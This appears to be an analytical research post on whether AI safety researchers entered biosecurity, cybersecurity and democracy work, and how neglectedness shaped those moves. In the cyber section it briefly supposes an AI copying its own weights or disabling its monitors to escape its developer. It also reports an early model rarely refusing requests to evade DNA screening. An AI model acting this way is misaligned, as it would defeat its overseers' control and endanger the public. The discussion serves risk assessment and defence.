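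| Anthropic | CB-1: the model gives someone with a basic technical background meaningful help in making a known weapon | CB-2: the model can replace the rare experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons | Claude Mythos 5.1 meets CB-1 (September); Claude Mythos 5.2 does not meet CB-2 (November) |

OpenAI applied its lower threshold as a precaution, before it had proof. In July 2025 it treated its ChatGPT agent as High while acknowledging that it had no definitive evidence that the agent could provide meaningful help. The rating for GPT-6 Astra was also precautionary. The model passed three of four tests, two of which may have become too easy to be informative, and OpenAI acknowledged that further laboratory studies might change its conclusion.

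GPT-6 Astra did not exceed the mark on any of the four tests that OpenAI now uses for the Critical threshold. OpenAI admits that it is hard to know where to set those marks, and it consulted 14 outside experts about the three newest. It published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) doubted that the new models deserved the Critical rating in biology, but was "not so confident" that they didn't.

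Anthropic has also found its higher threshold difficult to apply. In June 2026 it judged that Claude Mythos 5 fell short of CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It thought the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) records that the company had revised its threshold for new weapons by August. In September Anthropic placed Claude Mythos 5.1 below CB-2, again noting some uncertainty.

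In November, Anthropic gave teams of experts 16 hours to work with Claude Mythos 5.2 on harmless stand-in problems, one of them about viruses that infect bacteria. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results. Graders estimated that the teams would have needed 15 working days to produce the same reports without the model, compared with 8.4 days for Claude Opus 5.5. Of the 16 people on the virus problem, 13 thought they could not have finished in time on their own. However, no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model repeatedly rated its ideas as more original than they were.

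Mowshowitz agreed that the model had not crossed the threshold, but objected that Anthropic had not explained what result would have shown that it had crossed. He also doubted that the method would catch a sudden jump in ability in advance. MCNAIR reviewed the public evidence behind the decision on Claude Mythos 5.1 and noted that the decision depended on labour-intensive tests with people. At both companies, employees decide whether a model the company wants to sell is too dangerous.

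### How close is the threat?

Developers' thresholds do not mean that an attack is likely. Abi Olvera, in *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, interviewed biosecurity professionals with decades of laboratory experience and came away reassured. They told her that biological weapons are hard to make and not much use to most attackers, who can't aim a contagious virus or control when it spreads. The anthrax letters of 2001 were the only bioterrorist attack since the 1980s to kill anyone. AI makes some steps towards a bioweapon easier, but it also makes bombs and cyberattacks easier, so Olvera sees little change yet in which weapon an attacker would choose.

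She also thinks a big reason the threat looks more imminent in public discussion than it does to practitioners is who writes about it. The people who know most about these weapons work in laboratories and government agencies and seldom write about them in public. Advocacy and policy organisations write instead, and their incentives push them towards the worst case.

Moulange argues that many sceptics have not kept up with the research. He still meets experts in biosecurity or security studies who call tacit knowledge an insurmountable barrier and have never heard of the Virology Capabilities Test. He agrees that studies of novices have mostly found little uplift, but thinks researchers tested the wrong people. He also rejects the saying that nature is the worst bioterrorist, because engineers routinely improve on nature and could do the same with a pathogen. He puts the chance of an AI-enabled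 viral pandemic in 2026 at 1–2% and expects the annual risk to rise. Even if it stayed constant, the risk over a decade would be 10–18%.

The trial of novices supports the view of Olvera's practitioners, while Anthropic's studies of trained biologists support Moulange's. The historical record doesn't settle the disagreement, because at a probability of 1–2% a year, more than 80% of decades would pass without such a pandemic, and almost all of the record predates capable AI. The practitioners also disagree among themselves. Two of the experts Olvera consulted estimated how many Americans have the resources to misuse viral genomes. One estimated around ten thousand or more, and the other estimated between 40 and 70 after allowing for the difficulty of the work.

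Her point about incentives is partly fair, because an organisation devoted to catastrophic biological risk has reason to dwell on catastrophes. But Hong and colleagues published a trial in which AI made no significant difference to the main outcome, and SecureBio reported that GPT-6.2 Astra was not "a distinct step change in biological capabilities". Neither group would have reported its findings this way if it had wanted only to raise the alarm.

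Much of the disagreement is about motive. Olvera's argument is strongest for attackers with a political or military aim, who would find a bomb more practical. It is weaker for attackers who want to kill as many people as possible, because a weapon that spreads out of control appeals to them. Nobody knows how many such people have the training to benefit from AI, and testing models won't reveal the number.

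If Olvera is right, the case for working on AI-enabled bioweapons is weaker because the problem is less important, though no more crowded than before.

### What biosecurity could have done alone

Established specialists could have measured a good deal about what AI models can do without AI safety researchers. Anyone can buy access to a released model and question it, and virologists wrote the questions in the Virology Capabilities Test. Biosecurity also had defences under way that work whether or not an attacker has used AI. Some companies that make DNA to order screen for dangerous sequences, and the US government requires such screening for the research it funds. Broad-spectrum vaccines are in clinical trials. Much of the established field's defensive work therefore carries over to AI-enabled bioweapons.

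It is close to zero for testing models before release, because only developers can grant access to them. OpenAI gave SecureBio access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026, about three weeks before the public launch. SecureBio tested several versions, including one without any biological safeguards that customers could not buy. In one test, with the external filters off, it asked an early version for help evading DNA order screening. The model refused only 2.1% of the requests, while earlier models had refused all of them under the same conditions. SecureBio reported this, and OpenAI supplied a new version that refused every time.

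Ordinary users were never exposed to that fault, since the filters on the public product blocked all such requests. The fault mattered because the model itself was a second line of defence, in case someone bypassed the filters or OpenAI switched them off for a trusted customer. An outside group found the fault while the model was unreleased, and OpenAI fixed it before launch. A virologist at a university or a health agency could have found the same fault with access to the model, but had no way to demand that access.

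Developers also set the safeguards, which can hinder the field they are meant to help. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that the model at first blocked so much harmless biology that Anthropic cut the blocks by about 85%. It continued to block work that could be used for good or harm, including virology and toxicology. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that biomedical organisations can apply to use Mythos 5.2, the version with looser safeguards. Established biologists can ask for different rules, but Anthropic decides whether to grant them.

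Without AI safety researchers, the biosecurity field would probably have kept improving vaccines and screening, and some people in it would have tested chatbots after release. It is much less likely that anyone would have persuaded developers to give outside biologists access to unreleased models. Developers might have brought in consultants on their own initiative, as OpenAI did when it built a 60-question test of tacit knowledge with the biosecurity consultancy Gryphon Scientific, but the developers could then also have chosen what to ask the consultants.

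Several organisations now connect AI safety and biosecurity. SecureBio has the clearest roots in biology. Kevin Esvelt, the MIT biologist who doubts that vaccines would be enough, co-founded it, and its own virologists put questions to the models by hand. Moulange also recommends RAND's centre for this work, the UK AI Security Institute, which he calls the largest and most advanced, and its growing American counterpart, CAISI. RAND employs at least one of the biosecurity experts whom Olvera consulted, so there is some overlap between her practitioners and the people who test models. Staff at the UK institute also try to break through developers' safeguards, which Moulange says now takes them hours rather than minutes.

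Academic biologists also supply data. A good test needs answers that a model can't have seen in training, and scientists' unpublished results provide them. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) reports that, for one exploratory test of GPT-6.2, OpenAI collected 21 such results from seven academics and asked the model to predict them.

AI safety researchers treated biosecurity's size as an advantage. They could draw on virologists who knew why experiments fail, and on laboratories with results that were not in any model's training data. They are still recruiting from the established field. Moulange tells people considering a move that those with long experience in national security or intelligence are especially needed.

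## AI-enabled cyberattacks: entering a field with a large commercial industry

Companies and governments pay for cybersecurity because they would bear much of the loss from an attack themselves. A bank that lets thieves into its systems loses money the same day, whereas a drug company gains little by preventing a pandemic that may never happen. Cybersecurity is therefore a harder case than biosecurity for anyone who thinks AI safety followed a rule about neglectedness, because such a rule should have kept safety funders out of a field that others were already paying for.

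People working on AI safety took on two projects in cybersecurity. One is protecting AI developers' models from theft and tampering. The other is measuring, and where possible limiting, what AI models can do in cyberattacks. The published reasons for the two projects differ, as does the amount of help each gets from the established cybersecurity industry.

### Protecting the models

A model's weights are the numbers a developer produces by training it. Anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards.

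In *Information security careers for GCR reduction* (2019), Zabel and Muehlhauser suggested that people worried about global catastrophic risks (GCRs) consider training in security. Both worked at Open Philanthropy but were giving their own views. They expected that as AI improved, increasingly skilled attackers, mainly states, would try to steal it. A theft could put the most advanced AI in malicious or careless hands. It could also intensify a race between AI projects and leave less time for safety research. They also worried about biosecurity, where researchers who look for gaps in the defences against pathogens produce notes that would be useful to a bioweapons programme.

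The size of the security industry made it harder to recruit experts to work on catastrophic risk. Open Philanthropy had been looking since February 2018 for a full-time security expert to help its grantees, and had found nobody. Good candidates could earn six or seven figures running large teams at technology companies, and a small funder with unusual needs had little to offer them. Zabel and Muehlhauser expected a lasting shortage of security experts who cared about catastrophic risk. They estimated that demand was 3–15 people at the time, would probably pass 25 within ten years, and could plausibly reach 75.

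This argument from neglectedness relied on a very narrow count, which included people based on why they did the work. A security engineer who has never thought about catastrophic risk may still protect a model well.

80,000 Hours' *Why we're adding information security to our list of priority career paths* made a similar recommendation. It applied the phrase "extremely important, neglected, and tractable" to the problems that security skills would help solve, chiefly pandemics and AI catastrophe. It called the careers themselves underrated, while citing an official projection that the number of information security analysts in the United States would grow by 35% between 2021 and 2031. If neglectedness is measured by counting everyone in the field, that growth is a reason to go elsewhere, but 80,000 Hours took it as reassurance that anyone who failed to find a high-impact job would still have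 a good career. It also reported that AI companies found security roles important and hard to fill.

A 2024 report from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, did the most to define the project. The chief executive of Irregular, a commercial security firm, wrote it with RAND. According to Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, the report identifies 38 distinct ways of attacking a model's weights and defines five security levels, from SL1, which should stop amateurs, to SL5, which should hold against the most capable states.

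RAND credited existing security frameworks with "strong foundations". The gap it saw was that AI developers and policymakers had no common terms for threats and levels of protection. Open Philanthropy supported RAND's analysis of threats to model weights. Abbey Chaver notes in *The AI Infrastructure Security Shortlist* that the resulting report became a voluntary industry standard and features in the safety policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Chaver works at Coefficient Giving, but the judgments in the shortlist are her own.

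### What companies will pay for

A company has a commercial reason to prevent its own losses, and a much weaker one to prevent losses to everyone else. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a $50 million security measure lowers the chance that an AI developer's model is stolen by one percentage point. If the developer would lose $2 billion from the theft, the measure is worth $20 million to it, so it has no commercial reason to buy it. If the theft would also do $10 billion of harm to other people, the measure is worth $120 million in total. This gap between the value to the developer and the total value can persist however much the industry spends on security.

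In a career review of information security for 80,000 Hours, Jarrah Bloomfield observed that standard industry advice serves profit motives and regulation. Many organisations run a security department mainly to satisfy compliance rules, and its staff often realise they are making little difference. He added that when hackers break into a company, much of the harm can fall on people who trusted it with their information. Harm to outsiders was therefore a problem in cybersecurity before AI raised the stakes.

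One reader of the review asked why AI safety organisations couldn't hire ordinary security professionals and explain what they needed. A reply described a conversation with the head of security at a large technology company about the harm that could follow if an AI start-up lost control of a powerful model. The executive advised buying insurance. When the other person objected that insurance wouldn't stop a foreign state from using the model on its own citizens, the executive first answered that nobody could sue the start-up for that, then agreed with the objection. The reader found this helpful but concluded that if professionals have the skills and lack only the context, a few advisers could supply it, and few newcomers would need to learn security from the beginning.

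I find the reader's conclusion more persuasive than the original call for newcomers, and 80,000 Hours has since moved towards it. Its 2026 career review, *AI security*, mainly addresses people who already work in security, because they can learn about AI faster than AI specialists can learn security. It also warns that leaders in AI safety sometimes don't notice when their ideas repeat existing cybersecurity work, which is the "insider's curse" Lizka described.

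The desire to develop AI quickly is another commercial obstacle to security. According to *Securing AI from exfiltration*, security teams at AI companies want stronger protection but try not to slow development. The 2024 talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* concluded that governments would probably have to help solve the incentive problem and provide expertise the companies lacked.

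Ordinary security practice already covers most of what a developer needs against criminals looking for easy money, but much less of what it needs against a state, because many companies never try to keep states out. Some parts of the established field do have experience defending against states, and Zabel and Muehlhauser suggested that newcomers train at Google or in the American and British signals intelligence agencies.

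Tests by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) suggest that stealing a model's weights would give a thief a lead of some months over freely available models. Most of the leading Chinese models that outsiders know about are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download them. In 2025, AISI found that open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the most advanced ones in cyber ability. Its later tests, which covered progress up to February 2026, found a smaller gap. AISI cautioned that open-weight models might not match the jump that came soon afterwards with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, in which case stolen weights would be worth more. A lead of a few months may also matter a great deal to a government in an arms race, even if it matters little to fraudsters.

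### Measuring what models can do

In November 2023 Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) invited proposals for tests of AI agents, systems that use tools such as a web browser to carry out a task over many steps. Experts disagreed about whether agents would soon outperform people at nearly everything, and existing tests could not settle the question. According to the funder, "almost no existing benchmarks" measured progress towards the most extreme abilities, such as stealing or destroying billions of dollars in value, as well as replacing workers in major professions and automating AI research. The programme closed in July 2024 after paying out $25 million.

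Hacking was one item on a long list. The funder cited a gap in testing and did not take into account how many people were defending computers. It considered whether harder tests might speed up the development of dangerous AI, but judged that the benefits outweighed the risk.

One of the projects was Cybench, a set of security puzzles from Percy Liang's group at Stanford, the hardest of which take people days. British and American government institutes used it to test Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. By early 2025 the funder, Open Philanthropy, wanted harder tests. Its *Request for Proposals* on capability evaluations acknowledged that Cybench measured only a precursor of catastrophic ability. It asked for tests that covered an attack from beginning to end, with scores matched to what particular kinds of attacker can do, and pointed to the attacker categories in RAND's report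 on protecting models.

The same call gave a reason that has no equivalent in ordinary cybersecurity. AI developers had promised to take certain precautions once their models reached set levels of ability, and such promises are only as reliable as the tests used to tell when a model has reached those levels.

The British government set up AISI in 2023 to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks from advanced AI. Within about two years, it had tested more than 30 systems. Its hardest cyber tests are "ranges", simulated networks that a model tries to take over on its own. In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack on a small and weakly defended company network. The model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts.

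AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) covers a much harder range, with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) adds that AISI spent five months building the range with the security firm SpecterOps, and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. AISI tested three OpenAI models.

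| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

If the true success rate were under about 78%, the chance of twelve successes out of twelve would be below 5%. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

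The conditions favoured the models in several ways. AISI had switched off their cyber safeguards, so the result does not show what the public could do with them. A setup error gave them more initial access than AISI had intended. Nobody was defending the network, whereas a real security team would have had a median of 15 hours to notice GPT-6.2 Astra and respond. Even so, AISI concluded that the results support OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical" for cyber ability.

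Companies do something that looks similar when they hire testers to break into their systems and tell them what to repair, but those findings apply to one company at one moment. AISI keeps the network fixed and changes the attacker, so it can compare one model with the next and show how quickly the threat is growing. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time on a network that its successors beat every time, which a client's test report could not have shown. This information is also useful outside AI safety. After the result, the NCSC told organisations to reassess their resilience.

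As with the biological tests, access to the models was scarce. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November, shortly before its launch, when security firms could not yet buy it. SpecterOps supplied expertise that AI safety researchers would have struggled to find among themselves. The established field therefore helped this project a lot with building the tests but little with getting access to the models.

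Hacking also suits this kind of measurement because the tests need no human participants, unlike the laboratory trial that Hong and colleagues ran. A model can attempt an entire cyberattack inside a simulated network, and once someone has built the network, each further attempt costs a few hundred dollars. That is probably part of the attraction for a community with many programmers.

### Was cyber risk ever called neglected?

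I found no safety funder or adviser who called cybersecurity as a whole neglected. 80,000 Hours now describes it as "a crowded market" in which very few firms work on keeping AI systems under control or on defending against states. It says much effort already goes into preventing modest harms from current models, but far fewer security professionals work on the worst cases. Zabel said much the same about biosecurity in 2017.

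The advisers also didn't treat cyberattacks as one of the gravest dangers. 80,000 Hours lists catastrophic AI misuse under "Emerging priorities". Its core problems include power-seeking AI systems, engineered pandemics and extreme power concentration, so the political problem that safety funders supposedly left aside now ranks above AI misuse. 80,000 Hours' *Catastrophic AI misuse* says that AI-enabled cyberwarfare alone "is unlikely to pose an existential threat to humanity". It treats cyberattacks mainly as a way to get something worse, such as nuclear weapons or the information needed to make a bioweapon. It doesn't argue that few people work on cyberattacks.

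If neither the size of the danger nor a shortage of people explains the interest in cyberattacks, there must be other reasons, and the written record contains several. I think the best is misalignment. An AI that its developers cannot fully trust might copy its own weights to another computer or disable the systems that monitor it. Both are hacking, so testing whether a model can break into a network also tests whether it could escape from its developer. In its 2025 call, Open Philanthropy gave rogue AI as one reason for wanting tests of how agents cope with adversaries. Before advanced AI, the security industry's customers had no reason to pay for defences against their own software acting on its own initiative.

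Tractability was another reason. Chaver points out that security problems are well defined and that skilled people have already developed many of the techniques, whereas much other technical work on AI safety is speculative. On this argument, the established field helps, much as virologists helped the people testing models in biology. Security is also useful if alignment research fails, because security measures work whatever the model's goals are, at least until the model becomes capable enough to defeat them.

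The timing suggests that the reasons developed gradually. A practitioner recalls in *How do we convince more cybersecurity professionals to care* that in 2020, a year after Zabel and Muehlhauser's essay, effective altruists did not regard AI security as an AI safety cause, and most cybersecurity people were sceptical that AI would change their field much. One person's memory is weak evidence, but it is compatible with the essay, which gave a personal view and described a job market of 3–15 people. The practitioner now calls AI security one of the most sought-after skills in both fields, and attributes this to agents and the publicity around Claude Mythos.

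Neglectedness influenced safety researchers' entry into cybersecurity, but only for narrow parts of the field that they had already decided were important. They did not start by comparing how crowded different fields were.

### Whether the funders stayed

Governments and companies acted quickly in 2026. In April, Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview and worked with selected partners to find and repair flaws in critical software. The Firefox browser team fixed more security bugs in its first month with the model than in the whole previous year. Anthropic released a public version eight weeks after the April announcement, but the US government forced the company to disable it within days, citing national security. *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes a British government centre that is testing how the most advanced models can help defend public services.

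A funder guided by neglectedness should respond by moving its money to something else. Chaver divided the security work related to advanced AI into areas, estimated how many people had contributed to each, and recommended some areas over others.

| Area | Estimated contributors | Top priority for Chaver? |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting weights and algorithms from theft | 30–40 | Yes |
| Protecting models from tampering | 30–50 | Yes |
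| Verifying how others use computing power | 20–30 | Yes |
| Using AI workers that may be untrustworthy | 5–15 | Yes |
| Controlling who can use a model, and for what | 2–10 | Yes |
| Preventing and detecting AI that escapes control | 1–5 | Yes |
| Measuring AI models' cyber abilities | 70–80 | No |
| Securing critical infrastructure | 150–200 | No |

She puts the total for her priorities at about 120 people, equivalent to 40–60 working full time. That is within the range of jobs Zabel and Muehlhauser forecast for 2029, although she was counting contributors. She says the estimates come from a fairly shallow investigation and expects to have missed some independent and unpublished work.

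Every figure in the table counts only people doing AI-specific work. Far more than 200 people work on securing power stations and hospitals against hackers, but Chaver left nearly all of them out, consistent with how she counted the areas she favours. However, the counts alone don't always support the ranking. The headcounts for protecting model weights and measuring cyber abilities differ about twofold, which is worth less than one point on the 80,000 Hours scale. The difference is far larger for AI that escapes control, where she found at most five people.

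Her better argument is about who will do the work in future. She expects the US government and OpenAI to put more money into the response to AI cyberattacks, and thinks hardly anyone outside AI safety will work on containing rogue AI. She is accounting for future effort, which Lizka had found that people tend to forget when estimating neglectedness. Her view also fits the commercial incentives, because customers will pay for protection against hackers, but few yet demand protection against the AI they buy.

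Chaver recommends a move within cybersecurity. The grant record is roughly consistent with that, but too thin to prove that neglectedness was the cause. The 2025 call that listed cyberattacks closed that April, and Open Philanthropy directed later applicants to its general programme on AI governance. Theorem, which develops ways to prove that AI-written code is correct, began as a nonprofit with Open Philanthropy's support and is now a start-up with commercial investors. Coefficient Giving runs an incubator that 80,000 Hours recommends to founders working on the neglected parts of AI security.

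Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) argued that AI safety and security as a whole still had too little money for the size of the risks. It compared the field with climate change, which received about 20 times as much from philanthropists. Like Berger in 2014, it compared only philanthropic money, so it left out what companies spend on their own security.

Chaver also lists arguments against her own recommendations. A superintelligent AI might get past any security, the work might be too expensive, and other neglected fields might be even smaller. She adds that better security could increase the concentration of power, presumably because only the builder controls a model that nobody can steal. 80,000 Hours also sees a danger in weak security, because an intruder could train a model to be secretly loyal to someone who planned to seize power.

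## Defending democracy: where the argument that others already work on it was made

Effective altruists have argued for years about whether to defend democracy against authoritarian leaders, mostly without mentioning AI. Some said outright that enough other people were already working on it. Most of these were individuals speaking for themselves on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site. One organisation, 80,000 Hours, also made the argument under its own name.

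### The profile that named political scientists

80,000 Hours' *Safeguarding liberal democracy* is a short, undated career profile. It suggests that liberal democracies are better than other governments at producing knowledge and economic growth, and that a drift towards authoritarianism could make disasters such as a war between great powers more likely. But it also says that political scientists, policymakers, politicians, historians and others already put "a great deal of effort" into understanding and protecting democracies. 80,000 Hours was not sure how to improve on their work.

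This is the closest argument on record to the one critics attribute to AI safety when they accuse it of inconsistency, but it is a mild version. 80,000 Hours said it would love to see more people working on the issue and named voting reform and election security as relatively neglected areas within it. It rated the issue "Sometimes recommended", partly because it doubted that one person could contribute as much there as in its top-priority areas.

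Still, 80,000 Hours recommended careers in pandemic prevention and information security, where governments and companies also do a great deal of work. Its defence would have to be that it defined the problems differently. The profile covers liberal democracy as a whole, so it makes sense to count everyone who works on it. 80,000 Hours treated the extreme case separately, as it did with pandemics. Its *Stable totalitarianism* covers regimes that might last for millennia, and calls that problem "highly neglected" because the organisation knew of nobody who worked on it full time.

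The two profiles are hard to reconcile on spending. *Stable totalitarianism* gives an uncertain estimate of $10–100 million for spending on somewhat related problems, including protecting human rights and resisting democratic decline. That is small for a field in which much work is supposedly under way. The profile also lists preventing the decay of democratic institutions as a way to reduce the risk of permanent dictatorship, so people who do that work are helping to address both problems.

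A reader asked on the Forum why so little had been written about safeguarding democracy and similar issues. Arden Koehler of 80,000 Hours replied that they were "mostly even more neglected" than AI safety, at least from a longtermist perspective, which gives great weight to the distant future. 80,000 Hours staff had therefore described democracy as both less neglected than the organisation's top priorities and more neglected than AI safety, which was one of them. Both statements can be true if the first is about everyone who defends democracy and the second is only about those who do it for the sake of the distant future. But a lawyer who has never heard of longtermism can still protect an election, just as an ordinary security engineer can protect a model.

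Nobody seems to have counted carefully before making either statement. In July 2021, *Towards a longtermist framework for evaluating democracy-related interventions*, by Tom Barnes and Marie Buhl, still listed the neglectedness of democracy work as a question for further research.

### What people said on the Forum

The objection was familiar by October 2020, when *When does it make sense to support/oppose political candidates on EA grounds?* answered a list of reasons for staying out of that year's American election. The first was "It's not neglected". The author conceded this, noting that partisan politics consumed an enormous amount of money and attention and that more money only encouraged the other side to match it, but thought this election was important enough to be an exception.

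Four years later, after Donald Trump had won a second term, *Averting autocracy in the United States of America* asked how to prevent the worst outcomes. A commenter who said they hated Trump as much as anyone thought effective altruists were unlikely to make much difference, because so many "well-resourced, powerful actors" were already trying to shape American politics. The reply was that this argument had been convincing during the election but was less convincing for the slower, less conspicuous work that followed.

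Sanjay started a longer discussion in early 2025 with *Is American democracy at risk?* He assessed importance, tractability and neglectedness, and rated neglectedness "moderately high" because the response seemed small compared with the threat. He suspected that the new administration was acting too fast for civil society to keep up. Shortly afterwards he read about nationwide protests and wondered whether to revise the rating.

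He compares the response with the threat, which brings importance into the neglectedness score. A million people might be too few for a very large problem, but one more person would still be a very small addition.

Several commenters disagreed with him:

- One did not think that combating authoritarianism was "particularly tractable or neglected", and so didn't want the movement to do much of it.
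- Another welcomed lawsuits against the administration but saw no shortage of money or lawyers to bring them. To be persuaded otherwise, this commenter wanted someone to name a particular legal issue that lacked support.
- A third considered lawsuits the main defence against authoritarianism in the United States, and one where effective altruists had no special advantage. People were also already working to elect Democrats, and voters would decide the result whatever campaigners did. Changing state election law looked more promising.

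One participant took Sanjay's side, having expected the area to be well covered and found it "far more ignored than I think is reasonable".

In *How can we stop Trump?*, from the same period, a writer called Denis urged effective altruists to resist the president. The post had 29 net votes against it after a month. Denis guessed at the reason, asking whether people preferred narrow problems that seemed more tractable and would rather "leave the global political problems to others". No reply in the thread confirmed this. Nick Laing had objected that an early version seemed to justify violence, and another reader blamed the way Denis had written the post.

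The most explicit statement of this argument came in 2026, after a member of a local anti-fascist group in Toronto wrote a post asking why anti-fascism got so little attention at effective altruism conferences and on the Forum. The post considered several possible reasons, including a short-term focus and the risk of partisan conflict, but did not mention neglectedness. A commenter called that the most obvious reason. The commenter said large, well-funded networks already did exactly this work, and listed civil liberties organisations, legal defence funds, pro-democracy charities, journalists, academic institutions, unions and anti-fascist groups.

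A participant in that discussion who had helped run an unofficial event on democracy said the Centre for Effective Altruism had kept the subject out of its San Francisco conference, citing the rules on charities and politics rather than the work others were already doing. This was the only organisational policy that came up.

The same year, Alene worried in *Half the World Is Trying to Promote Democracy; Shouldn’t EAs Help Animals?* that effective altruists would abandon farmed animals for a cause that her family, former classmates and protesters near her home had already taken up. She called that cause "one of the least neglected causes I can imagine". Tobias Häberli agreed, rating its neglectedness "very low". He also rated its tractability somewhat low, but with much less confidence.

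Apart from the 80,000 Hours profile, hardly anyone in these discussions mentioned scholars. They pointed instead to campaign donors, lawyers, protesters and charities. The commenter who included academic institutions listed them fifth of seven. Nobody argued that democracy could be left to political scientists alone, and even 80,000 Hours named them alongside the people who govern.

### The case for leaving democracy to others

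The argument is stronger when it rests on ordinary citizens rather than political scientists. People who would lose their freedom under a dictatorship have a reason to resist one, and in a democracy many of them can do so by voting, suing, marching and giving money. They do more of this when they feel threatened. Future generations cannot lobby for pandemic prevention, so it needs outside help more than a problem that millions of motivated people already work on.

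Others may also have already taken the best opportunities. Häberli pointed out that people have been trying to make democracies stable for centuries, so he saw little reason to expect easy improvements. New money would also be small compared with existing spending. A participant in Sanjay's discussion put donations to Kamala Harris's 2024 presidential campaign at about $2 billion, so another $10 million would have increased them by 0.5%.

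The 2020 post also described political contests as an arms race. If the result depends on the ratio between the two sides' resources, A and B, then one side's progress is k × ln(A/B). Raising A by 10% adds about 0.095k, but if the other side then raises B by 10%, the gain disappears and both sides are poorer. Vaccine funding doesn't provoke matching spending in this way, although bacteria and viruses can evolve resistance. The argument applies best to elections and much less to work such as securing vote counts, which opponents have no legitimate reason to match.

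Effective altruists may not be especially good at politics either. One of Sanjay's commenters imagined a few hundred of them, perhaps a tenth of the movement's full-time workers, going into politics with no more charisma or political skill than average. The commenter doubted they would achieve much, because politicians' unwillingness to act on good advice was a bigger obstacle than a shortage of clever people.

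This is a reasonable argument against spending more money on an American presidential campaign. It's a weaker argument against the whole cause, because it depends on the assumption that all work on democracy resembles that campaign.

### Importance can outweigh crowding

In the discussion about anti-fascism, someone replied that voting is not neglected either, yet most effective altruists still think it is worthwhile. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose one vote has a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding an election, and the better winner would be worth $1,000 to each of 340 million people. That vote would be worth more than $5,000 to the country, even though tens of millions of other people also vote.

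That shows crowded work can be worth doing, but a vote takes an hour or two, and nobody can use that time to cast a second one. A career or a large donation could go to another serious cause instead. Anyone recommending work on democracy over pandemic prevention would have to show that democracy's greater importance makes up for the smaller proportional effect of extra work.

Several people argued that work on other causes depends on democracy. One of Alene's commenters said that nobody could do much about poverty, factory farming or existential risk if every world power became a repressive autocracy. *Politics is an EA blindspot* suggested that the end of American democracy would probably damage effective altruists' causes more than their work within those causes could offset. Häberli replied that food, water and the internet are also necessary for other good work, and that this alone doesn't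 make them priorities. He cared about how far the probability of losing democracy had risen, and he expected it to be still fairly small. Evelyn, who campaigns for both animals and democracy, gave priority to democracy because she thought the risk of collapse was severe. She accepted that democracy was the less neglected cause, and she and Alene agreed about how many people were already working on it.

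The movement's best-known donors had not treated crowding as decisive. The 2020 post names Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, whose fortune has funded most of Open Philanthropy's grants, among prominent people who publicly opposed Trump in both 2016 and 2020. This was their own political activity, not Open Philanthropy's policy. By 2026 some effective altruists were openly recommending the same course. *Donation recommendations for effective altruists (July 2026)* advises American citizens and permanent residents to give directly to selected political candidates.

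### Gaps in a large field

In another reply in the anti-fascism discussion, a commenter argued that large political organisations have established roles to protect, which may limit what they notice and what they are willing to try. The commenter compared them with big health charities, which effective altruists have long criticised for achieving too little with extra money.

If that's right, the size of the field is a reason to enter it. Kes told Alene that effective altruists may be improving how other people's money is spent on democracy without spending much of their own. Power for Democracies, a group that recommends pro-democracy charities, tries to do this. Kes cited the precedent of Giving Green, which had directed $56 million to climate charities. Kes estimated that most of that money came from people outside effective altruism. Giving Green's method depended on climate change not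 being neglected, because it needed donors who already cared about it. Berger made much the same argument for biosecurity in 2014, when he hoped that a foundation could influence a larger amount of government money.

The reply needs evidence that the existing money is going to the wrong places. An adviser to donors who commented on Sanjay's post tried to provide some. He compared American democracy to a house fire fed by a gas leak, with most people fighting the flames and the leak getting the least attention. By the leak he meant the influence of money on politics, and electoral rules that combine partisan primaries with single-member districts. He would put effort there and into immediate constitutional crises, and less into problems in between, such as authoritarian candidates' campaigns. He may have underestimated how much work is already being done on the leak, since outsiders often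 overlook work they haven't heard of, as Linsefors's critics warned. But someone could check his claim by counting the organisations that work on electoral rules, whereas "democracy is crowded" is too broad to check.

A cause can also become less crowded. *Democracy Promotion as an EA Cause Area* identified the US government as perhaps the largest single source of spending on democracy abroad. In 2025 the government dismantled much of its foreign aid, which probably made that work less crowded. Attention to democracy at home also rises and falls with elections. *Destabilization of the United States* (2024) expressed pleasure at how many effective altruists had taken up the issue that election year, and regret that they had not done so in 2020 or after the attack on the Capitol in January 2021.

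### Forecasts that were too calm

Some people discounted the problem because they did not expect much to happen. One of Sanjay's commenters saw no serious risk that Trump would harass former officials, and predicted that he would not openly defy a court order, interfere with free elections or seek a third term. The commenter thought the press routinely exaggerated Trump's intentions and that fear of him was unwarranted.

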